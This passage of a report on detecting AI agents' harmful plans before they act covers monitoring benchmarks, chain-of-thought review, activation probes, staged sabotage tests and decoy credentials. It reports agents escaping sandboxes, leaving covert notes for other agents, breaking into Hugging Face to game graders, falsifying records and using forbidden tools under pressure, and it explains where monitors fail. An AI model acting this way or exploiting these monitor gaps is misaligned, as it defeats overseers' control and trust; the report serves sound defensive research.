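Half of the runs are dishonest, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. Two of the smallest models, Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma3-4B, scored almost exactly that. GPT-5.4's F1 of 0.815 is only 0.148 higher.

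Scores below 0.667 are harder to interpret, because F1 heavily penalizes monitors that rarely flag runs. A monitor that flagged nothing would score 0, even though not flagging may be right when it has seen only two innocent steps. Models with similar scores can also behave differently. GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the dishonest runs but flagged almost no honest ones, while Gemma3-27B missed only 14% but raised many more false alarms. Which model is more useful depends on the base rate of dishonest runs. At a realistic base rate, none of the models combined few misses with reliable flags.

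The guardrail models did badly because the prefixes contain almost none of the content these models are meant to detect. More training on known cases may not fix this. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 153,581 examples to detect misbehavior in complete answers. The model improved mainly on the kinds of misbehavior in its training data and did not reliably improve on unfamiliar kinds.

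### Shorter prefixes

Most models lost nearly all their ability to detect dishonest runs when they saw only the first 40% of the prefix. Gemma3-27B's score fell from 0.839 to 0.258, which would mean it caught about 15% of the dishonest runs if it raised no false alarms. In the grading example, the first 40% of the prefix is two steps, the meeting and the clearer rubric, and an honest professor would take both. For most models, then, the useful evidence came late in the prefix, close to the overt step.

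GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o are exceptions. GPT-5-mini scored nearly as well on the short prefix as on the full one, and GPT-4o scored much better on the short one. It is hard to see how two steps could reveal more than six. One possible explanation is that revealing wording was left in the early steps. In the second step of the grading example, the professor solicits suggestions "to increase apparent transparency", a phrase that would be unlikely to appear in an honest plan. GPT-5-mini might also recognize its own writing, but that wouldn't explain GPT-4o's result. *PreAct-Bench* is also inconsistent about the probe, ranking it among the leaders at every prefix length although its scores at 40% were close to zero. The results for short prefixes need repeating before anyone relies on them.

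### Reasoning and likelihood

Several Qwen3 models come in versions with and without reasoning, where the model writes out its thoughts before it answers. Reasoning lowered the average score at every size, from 0.017 for the 4B model to 0.208 for the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It also raised the share of dishonest runs that the largest model missed from 27% to 52%.

To find out why, the team read some of the reasoning behind missed runs and defined four types of error, which GPT-5-mini then used to classify the rest. Two of them accounted for most of the misses:

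- Legitimacy bias is trusting a step because it follows a formal procedure. In one run, a peer reviewer invites a junior colleague to help but keeps final control. The model noticed that this could be a problem, then dismissed it because the editor had approved.
- Local myopia is judging each step separately and missing the pattern. One model went through a plan for studying an online audience, called each step standard practice and never asked what the steps would make possible together.

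The other two, demanding proof of harm and accepting a benign purpose that the plan suggests, were rare. In the database example, a monitor with legitimacy bias would approve the backup token because backups are good practice. A monitor with local myopia would justify the token and the scheduled job separately and miss that the job could use the token.

The same reasoning seemed to help when the team asked for a likelihood instead of a verdict. People rated 40 prefixes from each domain on a scale from 0 (ethical) to 5 (completely unethical). Each model predicted the next step ten times, and the share of harmful predictions determined its rating. The team compared the models' ratings with people's using the ranked probability score, where lower is better. If a person and a model each give a single rating, the score is the gap between the ratings divided by five. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B improved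 from 0.679 to 0.357 and Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.425 to 0.251. GPT-5.4 scored 0.404. Gemma3-27B, the best model at flagging apart from the one that wrote the runs, had the worst score, 0.744.

Part of this advantage may come from the measurement method. A model that gives the same answer ten times gets an extreme rating, while people used the whole scale. When the team asked directly for a rating from 0 to 5, every open model it tested came closer to people's ratings, and the two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B were almost equal, at 0.179 without reasoning and 0.181 with it. An evaluator who wants a probability should therefore try asking for one before running many repeated predictions.

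### How far to trust the comparison with people

The human score of 0.907 suggests that the prefixes contain enough evidence for a good forecast, but the study favored people in several ways. The team removed annotators who scored below 0.3, which raises the average. The instructions warned people that dishonest plans often use professional wording, and gave two rated examples. The models got no examples, and their prompt asked how likely the plan was to contain something unethical, not where it would lead. A model could answer that question correctly about an innocent-looking prefix and still lose points.

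People agreed with one another only moderately, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.464 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Oddly, people averaged only 0.831 on complete runs, where the overt step was visible, although the two figures may not use the same measure.

The runs in *PreAct-Bench* are short, synthetic and in English. They are written as plans, which often explain what each step is for. An agent's log might instead show only the command that created a token, among several hundred others. The benchmark does not show how much harder forecasting becomes when the preparatory steps are scattered among that many commands, or when the monitor has to work out their purpose from the commands alone.

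### Harmful tasks split into innocent requests

DecomposedHarm, a benchmark from 2025, tests a related problem in which the user hides the goal. The user splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent, and the monitor has to recognize the harmful task they make up together. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the part with agent tasks has 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences. The harmful ones contain 3 to 13 requests, with a median of 7. A label marks the request at which the harm becomes achievable, and a flag counts as correct if it comes at or before that request. Mixing unrelated harmless requests into a sequence makes the harm harder to recognize.

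Most models score higher on DecomposedHarm than on *PreAct-Bench*. On the full prefix, GPT-5-mini scored 0.940 on DecomposedHarm and 0.852 on *PreAct-Bench*, and Qwen3-8B scored 0.864 and 0.727. The difference was small for GPT-5.4, which scored 0.844 and 0.815. *PreAct-Bench* describes the risky steps in DecomposedHarm as visibly problematic or already placed in a revealing context, which may explain part of the gap.

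Counting every early flag as correct obscures when and why the monitor raised it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* therefore adds the agent's replies to the DecomposedHarm sequences and counts a flag only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it completes the goal. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless runs, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the harmful runs, but only 14% to 50% within this window. Nearly all the other flags came too early. When the researchers inspected 21 of these early flags, many were on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and in one case nothing before the flag was harmful.

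An evaluator who wants early warning may want preparatory steps flagged, so this measure can count a success as a mistake. The monitor might also be reacting to the user's words rather than to anything the agent did. To test this, the researchers made copies of the harmful runs in which the agent refuses at the point where it would have committed to something harmful. With most models, monitors told to judge only the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes a similar case with a monitor that reads a model's internal activity. A patient asked an agent to adjust the settings of a brain implant, and the monitor's score passed the alarm threshold before the agent had done anything.

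A suspicious request is a useful warning when the threat comes from the user. In the database example, the company's request is harmless and only the agent's own actions could reveal the theft, so high scores on DecomposedHarm are weak evidence of performance in that case.

### Newer models and trained forecasters

*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) later tested newer models as monitors on a different collection of runs, having them judge each action before the agent carried it out. A monitor intervened in time if it did so no later than the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to intervene in time in 18.0% of the harmful runs and left 82.5% of the safe runs alone. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in 22.2% of the harmful runs and left 88.5% of the safe runs alone. The runs aren't cut off before the overt step, so a monitor can do well by recognizing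 a harmful action when the agent proposes it, without having forecast it.

Gu and colleagues also trained a small monitor, and its warnings were short. It first intervened at the last preventable step in 29.7% of harmful runs, one step earlier in 29.4%, and two or more steps earlier in 19.5%. In the rest, it missed the harm or reacted too late. The short warnings were partly deliberate. The training marks three points in each harmful run: the first visible sign of risk, the violation, and the last preventable step. The monitor loses points for intervening before the first sign, and between the sign and the violation it earns more for asking a question than for stopping the agent. It has therefore learned to wait if a theft shows no sign until the data is about to leave.

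Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a monitor to read the prefix, write a short summary of what will probably happen next, and then judge the prefix and the summary together. Training rewards a summary both for matching the real continuation and for leading to a correct judgment.

Without a monitor, harm occurred in an average of 43% of test runs across three benchmarks. With a monitor that saw only the first quarter of each run, the average fell to 28%. It was 17.5% when the monitor saw half of the run, 12.1% with three-quarters and 7.2% with all of it. The first quarter therefore contained some usable evidence, but the amount varied by benchmark. In the benchmark that tests long plans, harm still occurred in 49.8% of runs when the monitor saw only the first quarter, and an ordinary guardrail model did better, with 33.2%.

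Forecasting accounted for part of the benefit. When the trained monitor skipped the summary, harm rose from 7.2% to 12.3%. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the summary with a description of what actually happened next, harm fell only from 7.2% to 5.2%. Better forecasts would therefore have prevented little more harm when the whole run was available. The experiment doesn't show how much they would help when only a quarter of the run is visible, which is when forecasting matters most.

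### Forecasts several steps ahead

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly forecasts get worse the further ahead a model predicts. They gave seven models the beginning of recorded office and household tasks and asked whether a particular action would break a safety rule. In the office tasks, that action was either the one the agent had just proposed or one of the next five.

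Several models detected a much smaller share of the risky actions when they had to judge actions after the proposed one. Their overall accuracy often stayed fairly high because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that always predicts no risk is right 95% of the time. Evaluators comparing forecasters should therefore look first at the share of risky actions detected at the number of steps ahead they care about. But Qwen-AgentWorld, which was trained to predict how an agent's surroundings respond, remained fairly steady when it judged later actions directly.

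Zhao and colleagues then used the forecasts to block actions in live tasks. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the safety score in the office tasks rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, while task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. In the household tasks, blocking raised the share of tasks completed safely from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash. With blocking, office tasks used about six times as much text across the models.

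The safety score could rise even when the forecasts were wrong. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts for Qwen3.5-27B, so that risky actions appeared safe and vice versa, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1. The agent broke fewer rules because it got very little done, with task completion falling from 82.4 to 13.7.

Forecasts can also do harm by reassuring people or agents. In another version of the experiment, agents could ask for a forecast and decide how to use it. One agent that was about to publish something received a forecast of zero risk, treated it as confirmation and went ahead without checking further. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the database run. A low forecast after the first action mostly reflects how rare thefts are, so it is no reason to skip checking what the new token can reach.

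## Looking for purpose in the agent's reasoning and internal activity

The command that creates a backup token looks the same whether the agent wants to protect the sales reports or steal them, but the text the agent wrote just before it may differ. This text is the chain of thought, where a language model works through a problem before it answers or acts. An honest agent might write that it should save the old tables in case the transfer fails, while one planning theft might write that the backup storage would be a good place to collect data. A monitor that finds such a plan has to infer much less from the agent's actions.

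*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that current models rely heavily on their written reasoning for computation that takes several steps in sequence, so a complicated plan is likely to leave some trace there. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers search this reasoning for intent to misbehave, but also use other safety methods because some misbehavior will go unnoticed.

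### Two files on the same server

Two of OpenAI's training runs in May 2026 show how much an agent's reasoning can reveal about its purpose. On May 8, an agent couldn't open the online documents referenced in its spreadsheet task. It tried to reach the internet by exploiting an internal server for software packages, but failed and accidentally left a file on the server. On May 12, another agent, which lacked a protein database, wrote a file to that server on purpose. According to OpenAI, this agent had reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the database and might read a note left there.

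The two files would look much the same in a log of new files. The second was an early step toward the improvised message boards that agents later used in the Hugging Face break-in. The note contained a request for the database by name, so anyone who opened it could have learned its purpose without reading the agent's reasoning. But a token contains no such request, and the reasoning may be the only place where the agent states what the token is for.

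An agent's reasoning can also show whether it knew that it was exceeding its task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and full reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that some agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognizing that it was out of scope. Their actions alone would not have distinguished them from agents that had misunderstood their limits.

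Even an agent's full reasoning doesn't always show what its goal is. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find the solutions to their test tasks. METR concluded that they seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it on tasks they couldn't solve. Roughly 700 agents took part, so each account may be right about some of them. The disagreement would matter little to a monitor, because neither goal justifies breaking into another company.

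A monitor has to distinguish a plan from an option that the agent considers and rejects. For example, an honest agent may write that a backup account would solve its problem but that the company hasn't approved using it. A search for mentions of the backup account would flag this agent even though it decided not to use the account.

### OpenAI's search through past runs

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and final outputs of earlier training and evaluation runs, and studied how severe the misbehavior was across millions of them. The reviews covered at least three kinds of behavior.

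| Behavior | Example | Change during training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a task | Copying a hidden program that the agent was supposed to recreate | Rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident |
| Out-of-bounds infrastructure probing | Taking root access to change a post's timestamp | Rose over one of these training runs |
| Unauthorized communication between agents | Leaving notes for other agents in shared systems | Stayed roughly level overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply |

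The rise in probing matters most for early warning, because an agent that explores its surroundings often finds access it can use later. Probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access didn't work. OpenAI's graph covers only part of one training run, so it can't show whether probing develops the same way in other models.

The measured trend also depends on how well the review works. Suppose probing occurs in a share p of runs and the review catches a share r of these. Ignoring false alarms, the reported rate is r × p. If p doubled from 1% to 2% while r fell from 80% to 40%, the reported rate would stay at 0.8%. OpenAI's models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automatic graders, which makes a large distortion less likely here, but a later model might be less explicit.

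These reviews are weak evidence of how well a live monitor would have done. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight improved its recall. Its reviewers already knew which behavior to look for and could read each run to the end. They also had time to sort out mistakes. A review that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million. Researchers can check a sample of these over several weeks, but with a live monitor, someone would have to deal with each one while the agent kept working.

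OpenAI says that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, partly in response to it, so the incident is a weak test. Better evidence would come from fixing the monitor in advance, testing it on new incidents, and running it on ordinary work to count false alarms. The more basic problem in the summer of 2026 was that OpenAI had focused its monitoring of reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, not on research runs like these.

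Reviews after the fact still help investigators find causes, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) discusses this use. But they take a lot of work. The transcripts were so long that METR delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record. An investigator should therefore compare the reasoning and the reported actions with a log that the agent can't change.

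Visible reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* presents a training method that encourages a model to keep information about its eventual output in its reasoning. The method uses no feedback from a monitor and doesn't specify which behavior one will look for, so the model doesn't learn to evade a particular monitor. It substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning had become less informative. It also improved predictions of safety-related behavior on three benchmarks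 in models without this problem.

### Probes

A monitor can also examine what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a probe takes as its input. A typical linear probe calculates

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights learned from labeled examples, and b is a constant. If s exceeds a threshold, the probe raises a flag. The calculation is very small, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) presents probes as a possible cheaper alternative to having another language model read everything.

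Probes seem well suited to early warning because the activations they read occur before the action. The probe tested on *PreAct-Bench* did fairly well when given the whole prefix. But a probe that flags an agent before a harmful action may have detected only that the agent is in a risky situation, which honest agents encounter too.

Fomin, David and LeVi (2026) checked for this problem in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, using three methods, each on a different family of models. They measure performance partly by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

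Researchers found a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that distinguished a further-trained version of the model from the original with an AUC of 1.000, but it did not predict unsafe continuations. Its score never crossed the threshold in 143 contexts that ended just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model was given the beginning of an unsafe response and continued it. If those 342 cases were independent, a monitor that caught 1% of such cases would have had about a 3% chance of catching none.

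With Llama-3.1-8B, the team trained probes on the activations at the end of an unsafe opening, before the model either continued it or turned away. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's future behavior reached an AUC of 0.801, but it was right only 5.1 percentage points more often than a rule that always predicted the more common outcome. If 70% of the responses had continued unsafely, for example, that rule would have been right 70% of the time and the probe about 75%.

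When the team trained a probe on one subject area and tested it on another, the probe also gave no benefit in five of the six combinations. If a company trained a probe on staged thefts of customer data, the probe could therefore miss the theft of source code.

The third model, Gemma-3-27B, faced a scenario in which it could use a tool to commit blackmail. The team measured directions in its activations that corresponded to emotions, and the results made sense. They also tried steering, which means adding such a direction to the activations and seeing whether the model's behavior changes, to test whether the emotion plays a part in the decision. But the effect looked less specific to emotions when compared with the effect of steering toward unrelated concepts such as cats, weather, sports and geography.

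The most instructive control compared two scenarios that were identical up to a certain point. The model's internal states were indistinguishable until the scenarios diverged. Apart from tiny numerical variations, they had to be, because a model computes its activations from the text it has read so far. If the database agent is honest until it reads a file with planted instructions, no probe can find the theft in its activations before it opens that file. Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same internal state can lead to different actions, and even a perfect probe could then give only a probability.

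But a goal that the agent has had from the start may affect its activations throughout the run, so a probe could in principle detect it while the agent creates the token. The evaluator would still have to show that the probe responds to the goal and not just to credentials. A probe that raised a flag in 95% of thefts and 95% of honest migrations that involved credentials would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for those runs, so its flag would not help distinguish one from the other.

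Fomin and colleagues present these as limited negative results, and they tested fairly old and small models. Other results are more encouraging. *Goal-Drift Probes* followed a small Qwen model through simulated household tasks and predicted three steps in advance whether an attempt would fail, with an AUC of 0.989. Failing attempts might run longer, which would let a probe predict failure from the step number, so the study also removed all step-number information that a linear probe could use. The AUC stayed at 0.939 or above. However, harm may be harder to predict than failure. An agent that has lost track of its task may already be in a state that differs from normal work, but an agent making a backup as part of a theft may be doing the same work as an honest agent.

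Taking more than one reading may also help. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* applied a probe at every word or word fragment of a model's reasoning. Trends and fluctuations in the score across the whole reasoning separated future behaviors better than a single reading did. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* divides misbehavior into 18 smaller indicators and trains probes to detect them. These could give a reviewer more to check than one overall score, but they would need the same controls for situation and subject area.

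### Translating internal activity into text

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a more open-ended tool at Anthropic. It uses two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it in ordinary language.
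2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close to the original as possible.

The description succeeds only if it carries information about the activations. In the team's tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training progressed. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they pointed to cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The team supported such findings with independent methods. The tool would be useful to a monitor mainly in cases like these, where reading the chain of thought would have revealed nothing.

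But the training rewards any wording from which the second copy can reconstruct the numbers. It doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so a description could include a false detail and lose little reward. A reviewer who read that the database agent was "planning to send the data outside" would need other evidence before treating this as the agent's plan.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that translating internal activity into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This fits the results of Fomin and colleagues. A translation can accurately describe what the model is representing, such as backups or stored passwords, and still be a poor guide to what the agent will do with them.

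### When no plan turns up

Finding a stated plan is more informative than finding none. In this invented example, 1% of agents that create a backup token intend a theft, 40% of these thieves write down a recognizable plan, and a monitor mistakes the reasoning of one in a thousand honest agents for such a plan. The first row of the table shows the probability of theft after the monitor has read the reasoning. The second row shows the same probability if only 10% of thieves write down their plan.

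| Thieves who write down a plan | Probability of theft if the monitor finds a plan | Probability of theft if it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.9% |

A stated plan greatly raises the probability in both cases. Finding no stated plan lowers it from 1% to 0.6% at best, and hardly at all if most thieves leave their plans out of their written reasoning. The evaluator can partly measure these rates by giving agents a known side objective and counting how often their reasoning mentions it, though a real thief may mention its goal less often.

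A harmless explanation shouldn't count for much more than no explanation. An honest agent and one stealing the token can both write that it is for a backup, and language models acting as monitors already tend to trust steps that sound procedurally proper. Anthropic's filter for Claude Code avoids this problem by not reading the agent's explanations. A separate monitor can read the reasoning, as long as it can only use it to raise an alarm and not to overrule the scope sheet. The backup token then stays out of scope however good the agent's reasons are, and the agent has to ask for it.

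An explanation can still be useful if it gives the monitor something to check. If the agent writes that it needs the token to save the old tables before the transfer, a backup should appear before the transfer starts. If the agent begins the transfer without making one, the company should cancel the token and find out what the agent has used it for. Flags from probes and translated activations can also give a reviewer something to check, such as where the scheduled job sends its data.

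## Building test runs in which the later goal is known

Real thefts by AI agents are rare, so evaluators have to stage most of the harmful runs they need to test a monitor. In an agentic sabotage evaluation, evaluators give an agent an assigned task and a side objective, a second, harmful goal hidden from the monitor. In the database example, they would tell the agent to migrate the sales reports and also to send a copy to an address outside the company. If it then created a backup token, they could work out from the rest of the run whether the token served the migration, the theft or both. SHADE-Arena (2025), a collection of such tests, pairs ordinary tasks with harmful side objectives and measures how well agents carry out both and how well monitors detect the harmful activity.

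AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, used the same design in a study published in November 2026. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an agent worked on 30 tasks that involved writing configuration files for cloud systems. The agent also had a secret harmful task, such as disabling two-factor authentication, and instructions to avoid detection. A monitor built on GPT-5.4 read its actions and reasoning. The monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of the successful harmful actions when the researchers produced them with standard prompts, and the same monitor missed up to 23% when they prepared the attacks more carefully. An evaluator should therefore produce harmful runs in several ways and report the monitor's worst result as well as its average.

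### From a task to a test set

To test early warning, evaluators need to know when the agent prepared as well as whether it did harm. They could build a test set like this:

1. Choose an assigned task and write its scope sheet.
2. Choose a side objective that takes several preparatory actions, and define the overt step so that a program can detect it, such as the first data to reach an outside address.
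3. Run the agent with the side objective and without it, keeping the model, tools, files and assigned task the same.
4. Label each step by whether it served the assigned task, the side objective, both or neither.
5. Mark the overt step, or record that the agent never reached it.
6. Cut the harmful runs into prefixes of several lengths, and cut the honest runs at matching points.
7. Show the monitor the prefixes from shortest to longest, and record where it first raises a flag.

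The third step resembles the paired design of *PreAct-Bench*, but uses real commands instead of written plans. Runs with a harmless side objective, such as listing the largest tables, would also be useful. If the monitor flags these runs about as often as the theft runs, it is probably detecting extra work rather than theft.

To label each step with the goal it served, the evaluator can replay the run without that step, as *SkillScope* does, and see which goal fails. Neither the migration nor the theft would succeed if the table were not copied, so that step served both. If only the theft fails without the token, the token served the side objective. The labels also help explain why a monitor flagged a run. A monitor that stops a theft because of a temporary file's name is right by luck and will probably miss the next theft.

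The cuts in the sixth step have to match because a monitor could otherwise tell the runs apart by their length. It could also tell them apart by their cleanup, since an honest agent that finishes the migration removes its scheduled job and cancels its token, and a theft run cut at any point would include neither action.

Checking after every step gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 1% of honest prefixes, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 63% of honest runs that were 100 steps long (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The false alarm rate should therefore be measured per run, not per prefix.

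The outside address must belong to the evaluators, and the sales reports must be invented. After agents in one of its security tests acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened controls on internet access, begun monitoring test runs live, and reconsidered how it designs the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

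### Scoring lead time

If the overt step is action k† and the monitor first flags the run after action f, the lead time in steps is

L = k† − f

In the database theft, the transfer is action 5. A flag on the token (action 2) gives a lead time of 3, while a flag on the transfer itself gives 0. Suppose an evaluator tests three monitors on 20 staged thefts and 20 honest migrations, with these invented results:

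| Monitor | Thefts first flagged at actions 1, 2, 3, 4 | Flagged at the transfer | Never flagged | Honest runs flagged | Accuracy | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0, 10, 4, 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Cautious | 0, 0, 2, 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Flags everything | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 50% | 4.0 |

Accuracy is the share of all 40 runs that the monitor classified correctly. The cautious monitor has perfect accuracy, but it let the data leave in 14 of 20 thefts. A missed theft counts as a lead time of 0, and a monitor that flags everything has the best lead time. An evaluator who wants early warning would first decide what share of honest runs the company can tolerate interrupting, and then compare how many thefts each monitor flags before the transfer. The strict monitor flags 16 and the cautious one flags 6, but the strict one interrupts 30% of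 honest migrations.

A flag also has to come early enough to be useful. If stopping the agent takes as long as two further actions, only flags with L ≥ 2 count. The strict monitor then catches 14 thefts and the cautious one 2. An agent may take two actions in a few seconds or spend an hour on one, so the evaluator should also record lead time in minutes.

Twenty runs of each kind would be too few for a real comparison. By the calculation used for baselines from ordinary runs, a monitor that flags none of 20 honest runs could still have an actual false alarm rate of nearly 14%.

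### How long a goal can stay hidden

Sometimes a late flag isn't the monitor's fault, because an honest agent and a thief would start with the same actions. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed a way to measure this before any run takes place. They call a sequence of actions π non-distinctive if at least two different goals have shortest plans that begin with π. The worst-case distinctiveness of an environment, or wcd, is the length of the longest such sequence:

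wcd = max |π|, over all non-distinctive π

Worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is the largest number of steps an efficient agent can take before its actions must reveal its goal. In the paper's example, passengers enter an airport hall and walk to either the domestic or the international gate. They can walk four steps straight ahead before they have to turn, so the wcd is 4. One well-placed barrier lowers the wcd to 0 without making either walk longer.

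A simplified database task works the same way. Suppose the migration takes four actions: log in, copy the table, load it into the new database and check the rows. A thief who also finishes the migration needs a fifth action, sending the data out. The two plans can share their first four actions, so the wcd is 4, and the goal becomes visible only when the thief sends the data out. The company could require a separate permission for exports.

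| Rule for exports | Thief's plan that hides the goal longest | wcd | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission needed | Log in, copy, load, check, send | 4 | 0 |
| Permission needed at any time before sending | Log in, copy, load, check, ask, send | 4 | 1 |
| Permission available only before login | Ask, log in, copy, load, check, send | 0 | 5 |

The permission requirement alone gives the company one step of warning but leaves the wcd at 4, because the thief can delay asking until the migration is finished. Requiring the request before login lowers the wcd to 0. An agent that only has to migrate data has no reason to ask, so the first action shows which goal the agent has. A thief could try to export without asking, but the company can block that, and the attempt would be out of scope.

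Larger systems have too many plans to compare by hand, so Keren and colleagues have a planner control two agents at once, each with its own goal. The planner counts each step the agents take together as slightly less than a full step, so it keeps them together for as long as possible, but the reduction is too small to justify a detour. The number of shared steps is the wcd for that pair of goals. The wcd for the whole environment is the largest value across all pairs, and 20 goals make 190 pairs to check.

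To lower the wcd, their program removes possible actions, as the airport barrier does, and tries to remove as few as it can. It accepts a change only if the shortest plan for each goal gets no longer. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, it found an improvement in 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the type. The average improvement was about 3.4 steps in three of the four types and one step in the word-spelling problems. Many environments evidently can't be improved much under this condition. The export rule wouldn't meet the condition, because asking for permission adds a step even for an employee with a good reason to export data.

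The method assumes that agents act efficiently, that actions have predictable results and that the observer sees everything. The first assumption matters a great deal in the database example. If an honest agent may waste one action, it might request the export permission just in case. It could then share five actions with the thief, raising the worst case from 0 to 5. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended the measure to agents that don't act optimally. A simpler remedy is for the company to ask why a migration needs exports and refuse the request if there is no good answer.

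The export rule also gives no warning if the request doesn't reach the monitor, for instance because agents submit it through a separate system. *Goal recognition design with nonobservable actions* handles this case by counting the steps an agent can take before the visible part of its path reveals its goal, and by choosing where to place sensors. For the database, adding permission requests to the monitor's log would be enough.

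### Decoy credentials

A company can also add something to the environment that only a dishonest agent should have a reason to use. For example, a decoy credential looks like a working login but gives no access. No task requires it, so any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend research into agent honeypots, which are entire decoy systems designed to attract autonomous attackers.

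In the database theft, the agent lists the stored credentials and then must choose among them. Suppose 30% of thieves would try a decoy credential, compared with 1% of honest agents. The likelihood ratio would be 30, and a single attempt would raise the probability of theft from 1% to 23%. If the agent left the decoy alone, the probability would fall only to 0.7%, because most thieves would leave it alone too.

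More than 1% of honest agents might use the decoy. A coding agent that looks for another login after an error would try the decoy along with the rest, and an agent doing an authorized security test may have instructions to try every login it finds. If 5% of honest agents used the decoy, the probability of theft after an attempt would be only 5.7%. A decoy with "backup" in its name would be a particularly bad choice, because an honest agent might use it to make a backup.

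Evaluators can avoid some of these false alarms by triggering the alarm on an attempted login rather than on reading the file, because a routine backup or search may read every file in a folder. They can also put the same decoy in their matched honest runs and count how often agents use it. Even a correct alarm doesn't show why the agent wanted access.

### Pressure without a side objective

Evaluators can also learn a lot from agents that have no secret goal. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested how often agents would use a forbidden tool to complete an ordinary assigned task. Its 979 scenarios use simulated tools and cover four domains: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an agent acquires resources, copies itself or resists control. In the cybersecurity scenarios, using a forbidden tool would often count as a preparatory action,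 because Sehwag and colleagues based the tools on ATT&CK techniques, including ones for gaining credentials, higher permissions and lasting access.

Each scenario offers a safe tool and a harmful one, and the agent learns that either would complete the task. Its instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message that attributes the failure to the system behind it. After an initial round, the agent receives up to 12 messages that increase the pressure to finish, and each round lasts up to 12 turns. The messages use one of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, financial losses, the threat of replacement or a hint that nobody is checking. Varying the kind of pressure brings the total to 5,874 tasks.

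The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the harmful tool at least once. The last column gives the results when the same tool has a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure and harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
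| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

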